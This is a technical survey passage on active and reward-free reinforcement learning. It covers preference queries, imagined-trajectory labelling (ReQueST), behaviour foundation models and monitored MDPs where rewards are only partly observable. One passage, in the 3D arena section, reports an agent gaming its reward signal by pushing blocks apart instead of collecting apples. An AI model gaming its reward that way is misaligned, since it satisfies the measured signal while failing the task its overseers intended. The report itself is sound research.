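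The agent doesn't need to know Δ in advance. It can start with a guess of 1/2 and run the whole method, then check whether all the fitted probabilities are far enough from 1/2. If not, it halves the guess and starts again. This adds only logarithmic factors.

The method also works with rewards on a scale of n + 1 equally spaced levels, but the teacher's average answer must stay more than Δ away from every boundary between levels. Since the boundaries are 1/n apart, Δ must be below 1/(2n). For ratings in steps of 0.1, Δ must be below 0.05, so the factor 1/Δ² is more than 400, compared with 11 for the teacher who is right 80% of the time. A finer scale describes the owner's wishes better, but each extra level raises the smallest possible value of 1/Δ² in the guarantee.

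Kong and Yang tested the method on random two-step problems with 20 states, five features and 2,000 exploration steps, averaging over 100 trials. With Δ = 0.05, it found a policy within 0.02 of the best after about 70 queries, while random selection from the same pool needed about 200. After about 150 queries, the method's shortfall was 0.01. The formula for the bound gives 20,000 queries here, so the method can do well long before every reward is certain to be correct. With so few queries, accuracy still depends on how many are made. The method and random selection both explored first, so the experiment doesn't test when to make queries, only how to choose them.

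### Comparing whole runs

An expert may find it easier to compare two attempts at a task than to judge single actions. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that shows an expert two complete runs, or trajectories, and learns only which one the expert prefers. They assume that the expert prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

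1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = total reward of run 1 − total reward of run 2.

If the delivery robot earns 0.9 on one morning and 0.4 on another, the owner prefers the better morning only 62% of the time.

Their algorithm, REGIME, assumes that rewards are linear in d known features. It first estimates the dynamics with a reward-free method, such as that of Jin and colleagues. It uses this estimate to predict the average feature totals of every policy, then looks for the two policies whose totals differ most in a direction that the planned comparisons don't yet cover. It adds this pair to the plan and repeats the search N times. It runs the chosen policies only after the plan is complete, and shows the resulting pairs of trajectories to experts. Finally, it fits the reward to their answers and computes a policy.

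Because REGIME works with differences between policies, it spends no comparisons on unavoidable actions.

The number of trajectory pairs and the number of comparisons have separate bounds. Leaving out logarithms and the dependence on H, they are

trajectory pairs: (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε²

comparisons: κ²d² / ε².

The S²Ad term comes from learning the dynamics, which needs no experts, so the number of comparisons doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. An earlier method by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee collects a comparison with every pair of trajectories, which means the first bound applies to both its trajectories and its comparisons.

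The factor κ measures how uninformative a comparison can be. It is the largest value of 2 + e^x + e^(−x) over all possible differences x in total reward between two runs. When one run is much better than the other, the expert nearly always prefers it, so the answer gives little information about the size of the difference. κ is about 5 if a run can earn at most 1 in total, and about 22,000 if it can earn up to 10.

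This weakens the result considerably. With S = 100, A = 4 and d = 5, the bound on comparisons is about 310 times smaller than the bound on trajectory pairs when the highest total reward is 1. When the highest total reward is above about 4.5, κ²d² is the larger term in both bounds. At 10 the two bounds are practically equal, so the proof no longer shows any real saving in expert time.

Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by having the expert compare two actions in the same state. The factor κ then depends on the most reward that one wrong action can lose. If a run can earn 10 but one wrong action loses at most 1, κ falls from about 22,000 back to about 5. The expert's task is harder, though, because Zhan and colleagues assume that the expert judges each action by how well the best policy could continue from there.

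Because REGIME separates the two phases, many experts can work in parallel without waiting for the robot. The same trajectories can also be reused to learn other reward functions that use the same features. But REGIME has to search for the most different pair of policies, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, points out that this kind of maximisation is computationally intractable even when the number of states is finite.

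### Asking between rounds of exploration

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this search by choosing policies at random and asking for comparisons while the agent is still exploring. In each round, the simpler of their two algorithms does the following:

1. It estimates the reward weights from all the comparisons so far.
2. It draws a set of weights at random, with more variation in directions where it has little information.
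3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds a good policy for these weights.
4. An expert compares a run of this policy with a run of the previous one.

This resembles Thompson sampling. If the goal is to earn reward during learning, the agent samples the weights around its current estimate. If the goal is only a good final policy, it samples them around zero, so that only uncertainty determines where it explores. The second version needs on the order of κd³/ε² rounds, with one comparison per round.

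The table compares this with REGIME for S = 100, A = 4 and d = 5. All entries must be multiplied by 1/ε², and they leave out constants, logarithms and the episode length.

| Highest total per run | κ | REGIME, trajectory pairs | REGIME, comparisons | Interleaved, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 201,000 | 650 | 640 |
| 3 | 22 | 212,000 | 12,000 | 2,800 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 12 billion | 12 billion | 2.8 million |

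The interleaved method's bound on comparisons is lower than REGIME's whenever κ is larger than d. But with 50 features and a highest total reward of 1, REGIME's bound would be about a tenth of the interleaved method's. The table gives no number of trajectories for the interleaved method because its bound excludes the steps the reinforcement learning algorithm takes to find a policy in each round. These may be most of the method's steps, so the total amounts of data the two methods need aren't comparable.

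Asking in every round also makes an expert wait between questions. The second algorithm therefore collects trajectories without asking for comparisons until the information in them has grown by a fixed factor. It then selects the most informative pairs from the batch and has experts compare them all at once. It stops selecting early if the chosen pairs provide as much information as comparing every pair in the batch once. The number of batches grows only as d × ln T. With five suitably scaled features and T = 10,000 rounds, there are at most about 55 batches if the information doubles each time.

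Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the regret of this version grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers lost reward but not the price of the comparisons. They cite a proof that, in the worst case, any method with √T regret needs on the order of T comparisons. At a fixed price per comparison, the total cost would grow in proportion to T, so an agent that pays should ask less often and accept more mistakes, as in the medical trial.

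In a test where a cart had to balance a pole, the batch algorithm with selected comparisons earned the highest reward and used far fewer comparisons than the version that asked for them in every round. Both came close to a learner that saw the true reward. The answers to the comparisons came from a program that used the true reward, and the test didn't include a method that explores first.

Work from 2026 continues to interleave exploration with reward learning. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026), the agent runs two policies in every episode and receives one comparison. The paper proves that the average regret per episode tends to zero for a broad family of rewards and dynamics, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons below one per episode. *UBP2* (2026) describes a method that learns a model of the dynamics and the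 reward together, with no data collected beforehand. According to the paper, earlier methods often relied on stored transitions or a ready-made model.

### Which order costs less

Suppose an agent may query stored actions, and its data cover everything that an interleaving agent would have asked about. It can then ask the same questions in the same order and stop at the same point, so exploring first need not cost it any extra labels. It can also skip questions that the dynamics have shown to be irrelevant. What it may waste is steps, because it has to explore places that a few early answers would have ruled out. (Sending all the questions in one batch, as Kong and Yang do, gives up part of the advantage, since early answers can't guide later questions.)

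Exploring first therefore makes sense when steps are cheap and labels are expensive. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a simulator at £0.001 per episode, and customers rate how the robot behaves in each of a building's 100 rooms at £5 per rating. The robot explores for 10,000 episodes, which costs £10, and finds that every route passes through the same 80 rooms equally often, so only the other 20 rooms can affect its choice of route. At 25 ratings per room, the company pays £2,500 to learn a customer's preferences. Buying 25 ratings for every room before the routes were known would have cost £12,500. Having ratings earlier could have saved at most the £10 spent on exploration.

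Twenty customers with different preferences can share the same exploration data. Their ratings cost £50,000 in total, but the exploration still costs £10. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar case, in which a regulator has to judge a deployed system by several safety criteria after the data have been collected.

The balance between exploring and querying changes when the robot explores with real parcels. Suppose each morning of exploration loses 0.5 in reward and each query for a rating costs 1. The building has ten wings, and the robot needs 1,000 mornings to learn its way around each. The owner wants deliveries in only one wing, and a single query at a wing's entrance shows whether that wing is the right one.

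| | Explore first | Ask at the entrances |
|---|---|---|
| Mornings spent checking entrances | 0 | 10 |
| Mornings spent exploring wings | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Reward lost | 5,000 | 505 |
| Cost of ten entrance ratings | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 5,010 | 515 |

Both robots then pay the same for ratings inside the chosen wing. Asking early costs about a tenth as much overall, because ten answers save 9,000 mornings of exploration. If ten owners in turn each wanted a different wing, the second robot would also have to explore the whole building, and its advantage would almost disappear.

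### When the agent may not explore

Some actions are too dangerous to try, but a reward-free explorer tries every action in every state it can reach, without rewards to indicate which ones do harm. Doctors, for example, can't give patients exploratory treatments just to collect data, so the agent has to start from existing records.

Kong and Yang's method can choose its questions from such records, with the same bound on queries. The bound on the policy's shortfall then sums 1/√(N + 1) over the actions that the best policy takes, where N is the number of times each action appears in the records. Having four times as many records roughly halves this bound. But if the best treatment never appears in them, its term is 1, and ratings of other treatments can't reduce it.

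*Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulator to the records. The agent chooses a state and a time, a model of a doctor's decisions chooses the treatment, and the simulator returns the reward and the next state. The agent concentrates its queries on comparisons between policies that the records don't settle. It has no reason to ask about a poorly covered state if the answer can't affect the choice between these policies.

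In three artificial environments and a partly simulated drug-response problem, this approach needed 3 to 22 times fewer queries to certify a good policy than spreading queries evenly or according to coverage. Each query also reveals a transition, so the saving is in reward and transition data combined. If the simulated doctor never chooses a particular treatment in some state, queries can't add to what the records show about it, and the agent may have to stop without guaranteeing its target accuracy.

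## Exploring first and labelling afterwards in navigation, driving and robot control

The guarantees for exploring first rely on counting visits to each state, or on features chosen in advance. A car with a camera rarely records the same image twice, so its designers usually train a neural network to predict what the car will see after each action. The car can still explore without rewards and collect labels later. But the network only approximates the dynamics, so a person who labels its predictions may be judging something that could never happen.

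### Asking about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe a method called ReQueST, in which a person labels behaviour that the agent has only imagined:

1. The agent acts at random, and a network learns from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. A program uses this model to compose a trajectory that should be informative to label.
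3. A person marks each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. A group of networks, the reward model, learns to predict these labels. Each label has a fixed reward, for example 10, 0 and −1. A step with a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being unsafe then gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with the predictions. The agent then plans with both models and acts in the real environment.

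Ideally, the program would compose the trajectory whose labels would most improve the agent's later performance. This is too hard to compute when states are images, so Reddy and colleagues use four simpler criteria, each of which produces its own trajectories:

- Uncertainty: the networks disagree about the label. If two networks give a step a 95% chance of being good and two give it 5%, the score is high. If all four give it 50%, the score is zero, although the average is the same.
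- High predicted reward: this reveals states that the reward model wrongly rates as good, which the agent would otherwise seek out.
- Low predicted reward: this adds examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary behaviour.
- Novelty: the trajectory is unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

The program searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

score(τ) + λ × log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the learned model. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic, while λ = 0 allows impossible ones.

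In the navigation test, a point moves across a square that contains a goal and a trap. It starts far from the trap during training but close to it in the final test, where it has to go around the trap to reach the goal. Reddy and colleagues set λ = 0, so a query could show the point anywhere in the square. (The point moves at most 1% of the square's width per step, so a realistic one-step query would have stayed near the starting corner.) The resulting reward model identified every trap state in the test data, and the agent never entered the trap. Two other methods collected labels only for what the agent did during training. They learned nothing about the trap, and their agents ended up in it about 75% of the time.

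The queries with high predicted reward also corrected a mistake in the reward model. At first, the model extrapolated higher reward beyond the goal than at the goal, so the program queried that area and received the answer "neutral".

However, Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics for this test into the program, so the test didn't measure the effect of errors in a learned model. When the agent started from the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than its competitors, and sometimes worse. Its advantage came from asking about places the agent didn't visit during training but would need to know later.

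In the car racing test, the program did have to learn the dynamics. It compressed each image to 32 numbers and predicted how they would change. When the program could choose the states freely, the imagined drives became incomprehensible, so Reddy and colleagues started each one from a real image and required every later frame to follow the model's predictions. ReQueST earned more reward than the two methods that used only real driving. It also did better than labelling random drives inside the learned model, which suggests that the criteria for choosing queries helped too. Leaving out the queries with low predicted reward reduced performance most, because the reward model then had too few examples of the car leaving the road. The novelty criterion mostly produced videos of a stationary car, since the car was nearly always moving in the labelled data.

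A program that knew the true reward answered all the queries in these tests, so no person had to make sense of the imagined images.

### People label a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with human raters. The agent sees an arena in first person, and its task is to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

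Random exploration would have caused many falls, so 20 contractors explored the arena instead. They were told to go everywhere, including the edges, without falling off. A network learned the dynamics from their 15,000 recordings. Contractors then watched short clips generated by this network and drew a "reward sketch" for each, a curve that rises as an apple gets closer and drops to its minimum near the edge. They sketched 500 clips of random actions and 200 clips made to have a high or low predicted reward. To act, the agent simulated 128 sequences of 100 actions, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one and planned again.

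The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent given the true rewards ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings with falls and repeated the training, the final agent was about as safe as before. This is probably because contractors also gave low ratings to being near the edge, so the agent could learn to keep away without seeing a fall. Rahtz and colleagues caution that some dangers come without such a warning, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor.

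In another version, the distance between two blocks signalled the reward to the ordinary agent. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and collected hardly any apples. The ReQueST agent, which took its rewards from the model trained on the sketches, was the only one that could do the task.

People spent 160 hours exploring on the agent's behalf, which was 94% of their time, and 10 hours on the sketches. In active reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent learns the dynamics itself without incurring query costs. Asking for half as many sketches would have reduced the total by only 3%. Exploring first may still save time if several tasks share the same dynamics model. If each of ten tasks needed 10 hours of sketches, the total would be 260 hours with a shared model and 1,700 hours with a new model for each task.

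The kind of label mattered more than the number. Performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches, but when contractors used the original method's three labels instead, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The agent ate an apple in only about 10 of the 500 random clips, so nearly all the "good" labels had to come from those. A sketch also gives useful information about clips in which the agent only approaches an apple.

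### Collect, relabel, learn

An agent can store its exploration data, label it with rewards and learn a policy from it, instead of imagining new behaviour. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach, called ExORL, on simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a robot arm.

They collected data in nine ways. One was to act at random. The other eight gave the agent an invented reward, such as one for reaching unfamiliar states or encountering transitions it predicted badly. Each method usually recorded a million steps. A program then computed the task reward for every stored step, and five learning algorithms trained on the labelled data without further interaction.

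An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't test its guesses, so the method of Li and colleagues plans pessimistically. Data from an agent that was already good at one task contain few alternative actions, and an ordinary algorithm may give a high value to an untried action. Specialised algorithms therefore stay close to the recorded actions or lower the values of unfamiliar ones.

Yarats and colleagues found that this caution could be a disadvantage with exploratory data. TD3, an ordinary algorithm without it, usually beat the three specialised ones. They explain that diverse data already cover the results of many different actions, so the algorithm has less need to guess. The specialised algorithm TD3+BC did best when the data came from an agent trained for the same task.

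Exploratory data were also better for learning several tasks. Yarats and colleagues trained walkers to stand, walk, run and flip, using either exploratory data or data from a walker that had been learning to stand. Average performance was 106% higher with the exploratory data. On new tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with a mixture containing only 25% exploratory data as with exploratory data alone.

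Exploration without a task also had limits. For the robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which sent the arm to positions outside its workspace where there was little reward. A few early labels might have kept the arm closer to the useful area. The cheetah stayed well below the best known running performance, probably because the data contained too few examples of fast running. The walker ran better with more data, but the gains were levelling off at ten million steps, before performance was optimal.

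ExORL shows that an agent can explore before anyone specifies a task, but it doesn't show that this saves labels. A program computes the reward for every stored step, so no one has to label them by hand. Rahtz and colleagues obtained about 25,000 reward values from 10 hours of sketching. At that rate, labelling a million steps would take about 400 hours for each task. Yarats and colleagues mention that a learned reward function could replace the program, but they did not test one.

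### Policies that are ready before the task

With ExORL, the agent still has to train a new policy for every task. Behaviour foundation models do most of this work in advance. From data without rewards, such a model learns to describe each state s by d numbers, called features and written φ(s). It also learns a whole family of policies, one for each list of weights z. The policy for z should be the best one for the reward

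r(s) = φ(s) · z,

which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. When someone specifies a task, the program only has to find the right z, usually by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimise the total squared error on a set of labelled states. The agent can then use the corresponding policy immediately, without further training.

This is often called "zero-shot" learning, but it needs labels. According to Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, a standard choice is 50,000 labelled samples per task. Their own method, OpTI-BFM, finds z while the agent acts. For each policy, the pretrained model can predict ψ, the total of each feature that the policy will collect, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected return is then ψ · z, much as the value of a policy in a small environment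 depends on how often it visits each state. At every step, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

ψ · ẑ + β × (uncertainty of this estimate),

where ẑ is the current estimate of z and β sets the degree of optimism. The agent then sees the reward of the state it reaches, updates ẑ and chooses again.

On twelve tasks with a simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped, this method matched the policy based on 50,000 labels within five episodes, or 5,000 steps. The label counts can be compared using the sketching rate from the 3D test:

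| Method | Reward labels per task | Source of the labels | Hours at 2,500 labels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL | 1,000,000 | program | 400 |
| Standard task inference | 50,000 | program | 20 |
| ReQueST in 3D | 25,000 | people | 10 |
| OpTI-BFM | 5,000 | program | 2 |

(The tasks differ, and some are harder to judge than others, so the hours are only a rough guide.)

Optimism works here because the labels, unlike those in the medical trial, are free. Rupf and colleagues note that an agent could be more efficient if it also chose when to request a label.

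They also fitted z to the first n labelled steps from different sources and compared the resulting policies. Data from OpTI-BFM tended to give better policies than the same amount of data from an exploration method that ignored the task. So even an agent that has learned the dynamics in advance can need fewer labels if it uses the early ones to decide where to go next.

### Errors that more labels cannot repair

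A task can go wrong even if every label is correct. Suppose a pretrained delivery robot represents each place with two features and should go to the reception desk. Its stored data contain 600 states in a corridor, 390 in a yard and 10 at the desk.

| Place | Features | True reward | Predicted, all 1,000 labels | Predicted, equal numbers of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
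| Yard | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Desk | (0.8, 0.8) | 1 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

No choice of z can reproduce all three rewards, so least squares can only approximate them. With all 1,000 labels, it fits the corridor and the yard almost exactly because they make up 99% of the data, and the robot stays in the corridor. With equal numbers of labels from each place, the predictions for the corridor and the yard are much worse, but the desk has the highest predicted reward, so the robot goes there. With thousands of extra labels in the original proportions, the robot would still stay in the corridor.

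Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, address this problem with a method called BLS. It starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts z to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, without moving too far from the original predictions. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks with few rewarding states, BLS raised the average success rate across five ways of learning the features from 28.7% to 35.1%. Two older methods that used 20 episodes of labelled interaction per task reached 20.8% and 27.7%.

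The improved method still fails in most attempts, so better use of the labels solves only part of the problem. It was not compared with OpTI-BFM, which Rupf and colleagues tested on tasks where rewards are more evenly spread. Their figure of 5,000 labels may therefore not apply to tasks with rare rewards.

Adding features doesn't necessarily help either. In one maze, Tu and colleagues increased the features from 50 to 500 while keeping the number of labels fixed. The success rate fell from 74% to 9% for least squares, but only from 88% to 80% for BLS.

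Rupf and colleagues analyse what happens to their guarantee when the pretrained model is imperfect. Let ζ be the part of the reward that the features can't express, and ξ the error in the predicted feature totals. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the regret after n episodes by

d√n + ζdn + ξ√d × n^(3/2).

If both errors are zero, only the first term remains, and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, the bound no longer guarantees this, however many labels the agent receives. (The proof covers a simpler version that changes policy only between episodes.)

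When people label imagined images, errors in the dynamics model also affect the labels. In the 3D test by Rahtz and colleagues, apples sometimes flickered in and out of view as the agent moved, and long sequences could degrade into a jumble of colours. If the first frame did not show the red blocks, the model could generate them in arbitrary places. The contractors had instructions to give a zero rating when an apple vanished or the picture became too blurred to judge. These ratings were correct for the images, but they could teach the reward model that approaching a real apple earned no reward.

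The same errors then affected planning. The predicted reward rose and fell as apples flickered, and sometimes failed to rise as the agent approached one. In one case, the agent considered going to a visible apple but turned away because the reward model had not responded to it. Better exploration data would help with some of this, but even a model trained on 100,000 recordings showed similar faults. Rahtz and colleagues therefore suspect that their network's design was the main limit. Video models have improved a great deal since 2022, so blurred images are probably less of a problem now, but a sharper model can still be wrong about unexplored places.

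The labelled clips also did not necessarily resemble the agent's final behaviour, since some came from random actions and others from the search for high or low predicted rewards. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why a reward model's accuracy on held-out sketches poorly predicted the agent's performance.

They chose the settings of the reward model by how well the agent performed in the actual arena. In principle, they could have tested the agent inside the learned model first, but that model was not accurate enough. They acknowledge that choosing settings this way would not be possible in a real-world application, where the method is meant to find dangerous behaviour before the agent is deployed.

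## A corridor with a button: when seeing a reward requires a detour

Labelling afterwards works only if someone can still judge what the agent did. In some tasks the reward is visible only at the moment the agent earns it, and only if the agent has first done something to make it visible, such as fetching a sensor or finding the person who gives the ratings. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin near the agent's starting point and a large coin at the far end. The agent receives the reward for any coin it collects, but it sees that reward only if it has already pushed a button, and pushing the button carries a penalty.

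### Why the optimist keeps going left

A corridor has six cells, with a coin worth 0.1 in cell 1 and a coin worth 1 in cell 6. The agent starts in cell 2, and the episode ends when it reaches a coin. Pushing a button in cell 3 takes one step, gives a reward of −0.2 and makes the coins' rewards visible for the rest of the episode. Each step after the first multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, so the agent prefers to be quick. It knows the layout and that neither coin can be worth more than 1, but not what each coin is worth.

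The left coin is one step away, and the right coin is four steps away, which multiplies its value by 0.9³ = 0.729. An optimist assumes that both coins are worth 1 and compares four plans:

| Plan | Value if both coins were worth 1 | True value | Sees the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1.000 | 0.100 | no |
| Go right | 0.729 | 0.729 | no |
| Push the button, then go left | 0.549 | −0.107 | yes |
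| Push the button, then go right | 0.476 | 0.476 | yes |

The optimistic agent goes left and collects 0.1 without seeing it, so its estimate doesn't change. It does the same in every later episode, earning 0.629 less per episode than the best policy, which walks to the coin on the right without pressing the button.

The optimistic agent in the medical trial avoided evaluations because of their price. In the corridor, an optimistic agent would not press the button even if it were free, because the detour would delay the left coin by three steps and lower the coin's optimistic value from 1 to 0.729.

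Extra rewards along the way don't necessarily help either. Parisi and colleagues consider a corridor where every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. Each step right, towards the large coin, reduces the penalty, but the optimist still goes left because reaching the nearer coin ends the penalties sooner.

The agent could solve the problem in two episodes by pushing the button and looking at the coin on the right in the first, then doing the same with the coin on the left in the second. Compared with the best policy, these episodes lose 0.253 and 0.836, for a total of 1.089. The optimistic agent loses more than that in its first two episodes.

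### When the dynamics decide what the agent can see

To make those two trips, the agent has to know where the button is, what it does and how to get from there to each coin. In the earlier cases, an agent could buy a rating wherever it was, even if it knew nothing about the dynamics. In the corridor, it has to know the dynamics to get any reward information. Learning the dynamics isn't entirely free either, because the agent has to pay to push the button to find out what it does.

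Exploring first and asking for rewards afterwards therefore saves less here. An agent that explores the corridor with the button off learns the routes, but its stored steps contain no rewards and nobody can add them later, so it has to walk to the coins again with the button on. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) similarly distinguishes selecting stored steps for labelling from methods it describes as intertwining reward acquisition with exploration.

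*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this formally by adding a second process, the monitor, to the ordinary environment. The monitor has its own state, here "on" or "off", and its own rewards, here the penalty for using the button. At each step it shows the agent either the true reward or a blank. The agent tries to maximise the sum of both kinds of reward, including those it doesn't see. Active reinforcement learning is the special case where the agent can ask to see the reward in any state and sees it immediately.

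### Heading for the least-visited action

The remedy that Parisi and colleagues propose is to take exploration away from the reward estimates altogether. The agent learns one set of values for earning reward and a separate set for getting to places. At each step t it does the following:

1. It finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often. The state includes the monitor, so entering cell 6 with the button on and entering it with the button off count separately.
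2. It computes ln t / N, where N is the number of times it has tried that combination.
3. If this ratio is above a fixed threshold, it takes the next step towards that combination. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

A fixed order breaks ties, so the agent doesn't switch between two equally rare goals before reaching either.

For each goal, the agent uses an invented reward to learn a set of values that guide it there, much as in the method of Jin and colleagues. It can always see this reward, whatever the monitor shows. When entering cell 6 with the button on is the rarest combination, the agent follows these values to cell 3, pushes the button and then goes right, even though its reward estimates still favour the left coin.

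Unlike the method of Jin and colleagues, this one has no separate exploration phase. The agent can explore at one step and pursue reward at the next, and it explores less as its visit counts grow. Parisi and colleagues prove that the expected share of steps spent exploring up to step t is less than

(number of combinations × D / t) × (ln t / threshold + 1),

where D is the longest average time needed to reach any goal from any state. The agent can set out for the same goal only about ln t / threshold times, and each journey takes at most D steps on average. The share therefore tends to zero, although the agent still tries every combination infinitely often, and its behaviour converges to the best policy.

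This guarantee requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can see every reward under some circumstances, and that the monitor never shows a false reward. It also limits early exploration only weakly. With 24 combinations, D = 20 and the threshold of 0.01 that Parisi and colleagues used, the bound allows the agent to explore on up to 66% of its first million steps and 8% of its first ten million.

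### What the tests counted

Parisi and colleagues tested the method in eight small environments, mostly grids with a large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. They tested each one with fully visible rewards and with five monitors. One monitor hid the non-zero rewards half the time. To see rewards under the others, the agent had to ask at a penalty of 0.2, push a button that carried a penalty of 0.2 for every step it was on, pick whichever of four experts was available, or carry out a penalized sequence of actions in the right order. They compared their method with five others, including pure optimism, a UCB bonus and random exploration, and ran each method 100 times in every setting.

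When all rewards were visible and actions had predictable results, pure optimism worked very well. Hiding half of the non-zero rewards made it settle on poor policies. The new method was the only one that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs across the environments and monitors. Its advantage wasn't significant in River Swim, a row of six states where a current pushes the agent back to the left.

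In one 40,000-step run of River Swim with a button, the new method tried each of the 24 combinations of state, button position and action between 374 and 3,425 times. The other methods rarely moved around with the button on, and never tried some of the combinations. The new method had still not explored enough to stop, because the threshold at step 40,000 requires about 1,060 tries of the rarest combination.

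The tests measured how good the learned policy was but left out the cost of observing rewards during training, which matters if regret includes query costs. In a 6 × 6 grid where each observation cost 0.2, the agent observed about 7,500 rewards over 15,000 training steps, for a total cost of about 1,500. A perfect agent needs 11 steps to collect the large coin, so it would have earned only about 1,360 over the same period. The grid's rewards don't vary, so the agent could have learned all 180 of them (36 cells × 5 actions) by observing each once, at a total cost of 36.

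The method spends so much because it treats every combination as equally worth visiting, no matter how often the agent has already seen the reward. It solves the problem that optimism can't, but it doesn't weigh the benefit of observing a reward against what the agent gives up to observe it. Parisi and colleagues suggest that an agent with a model of the monitor could instead plan which rewards to observe.

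### Rewards that nobody can see

The convergence proof also assumes that the agent has some way to see each reward. This assumption fails if a sensor doesn't cover the whole building, or if the person who gives the ratings never works in the evening. Rewards earned outside the sensor's range or in the evening still count, but the agent can't discover them by exploring.

Suppose the left coin stays invisible even with the button on, and rewards can be anything from −1 to 1. The agent has seen that the right coin is worth 1, so going right is worth 0.729. An optimistic agent still values the left coin at 1 and goes left. A bonus of β/√N doesn't correct this if N is the number of times the agent has seen the reward, because N stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks.

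In the medical trial, the agent never looked because it was optimistic about the treatments, and no data ever contradicted that optimism. Optimism also goes uncorrected when nobody can see the reward, but there it makes the agent keep looking forever. A bonus for looking would help in the trial but make this problem worse.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) therefore combine optimism with pessimism. They aim for the policy that would be best if every reward that can never be seen had the lowest possible value. In the example, the agent assumes the left coin is worth −1 and goes right. If the coin were worth 1, the agent would lose 0.271 per episode by going right, and it would never learn this. But if the coin were worth −1, it would lose 1.729 per episode by going left.

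An agent can't tell a reward it hasn't seen yet from one it can never see. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about both, so it avoids places it should inspect. The method addresses this with two types of episode.

In an "optimize" episode, the agent pursues reward. It adds the usual bonuses to rewards it has seen at least once, and gives all others the lowest possible value.

In an "observe" episode, the agent ignores the size of the rewards and tries to see new ones. For each reward it has never seen, it computes how likely a further attempt could be to reveal it. After n attempts without success, the upper limit on this probability is

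1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, the limit is 95% after one failed attempt, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent goes where the limit is high, with a further bonus for combinations it has rarely tried.

Optimism works in these episodes because the agent always finds out whether it saw a reward, even when it doesn't learn the reward's value. Each failure to see a reward lowers the limit, so the agent gradually stops searching for one it can't see.

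### How long the agent should keep looking

The theoretical version of the method puts all the observe episodes at the start. With high probability, its policy is then within ε of the cautious optimum on all but about

SAH / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, leaving out logarithms. S and A count the joint states and actions of the environment and the monitor, H is the maximum length of an episode, γ is the discount factor and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a button reveals rewards only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as for one that always works. Kazemipour and colleagues show on a simpler bandit problem that this dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

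A finite bound is an advance on the result of Parisi and colleagues, who had proved only that their agent eventually succeeds. But the bound is very large, at about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps for River Swim with a button when γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1.

In practice, Kazemipour and colleagues spread the observe episodes out. By episode k, the agent should have used about log k of them, with a base of 1.005 in their tests. With that base, nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes are observe episodes. Their share of all episodes so far then falls to about 18% by episode 10,000 and 2% by episode 100,000. So even the practical version mostly observes first and pursues reward later, although observing now includes getting to the button.

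Averaged over 30 runs, the method did better than the one by Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 combinations of environment and monitor, and about equally well on the other five. As before, the tests measured only the learned policy, not the costs of training.

Kazemipour and colleagues built a maze called Bottleneck to test rewards that the agent can never see. It contains a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several cells whose reward is always invisible. The new method learned to reach the chest and avoid the invisible cells, even when the button revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The older method kept walking into those cells because its estimates for them stayed at their random starting values, between −0.1 and 0.1. When they gave the agent a correct model of the button in advance, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

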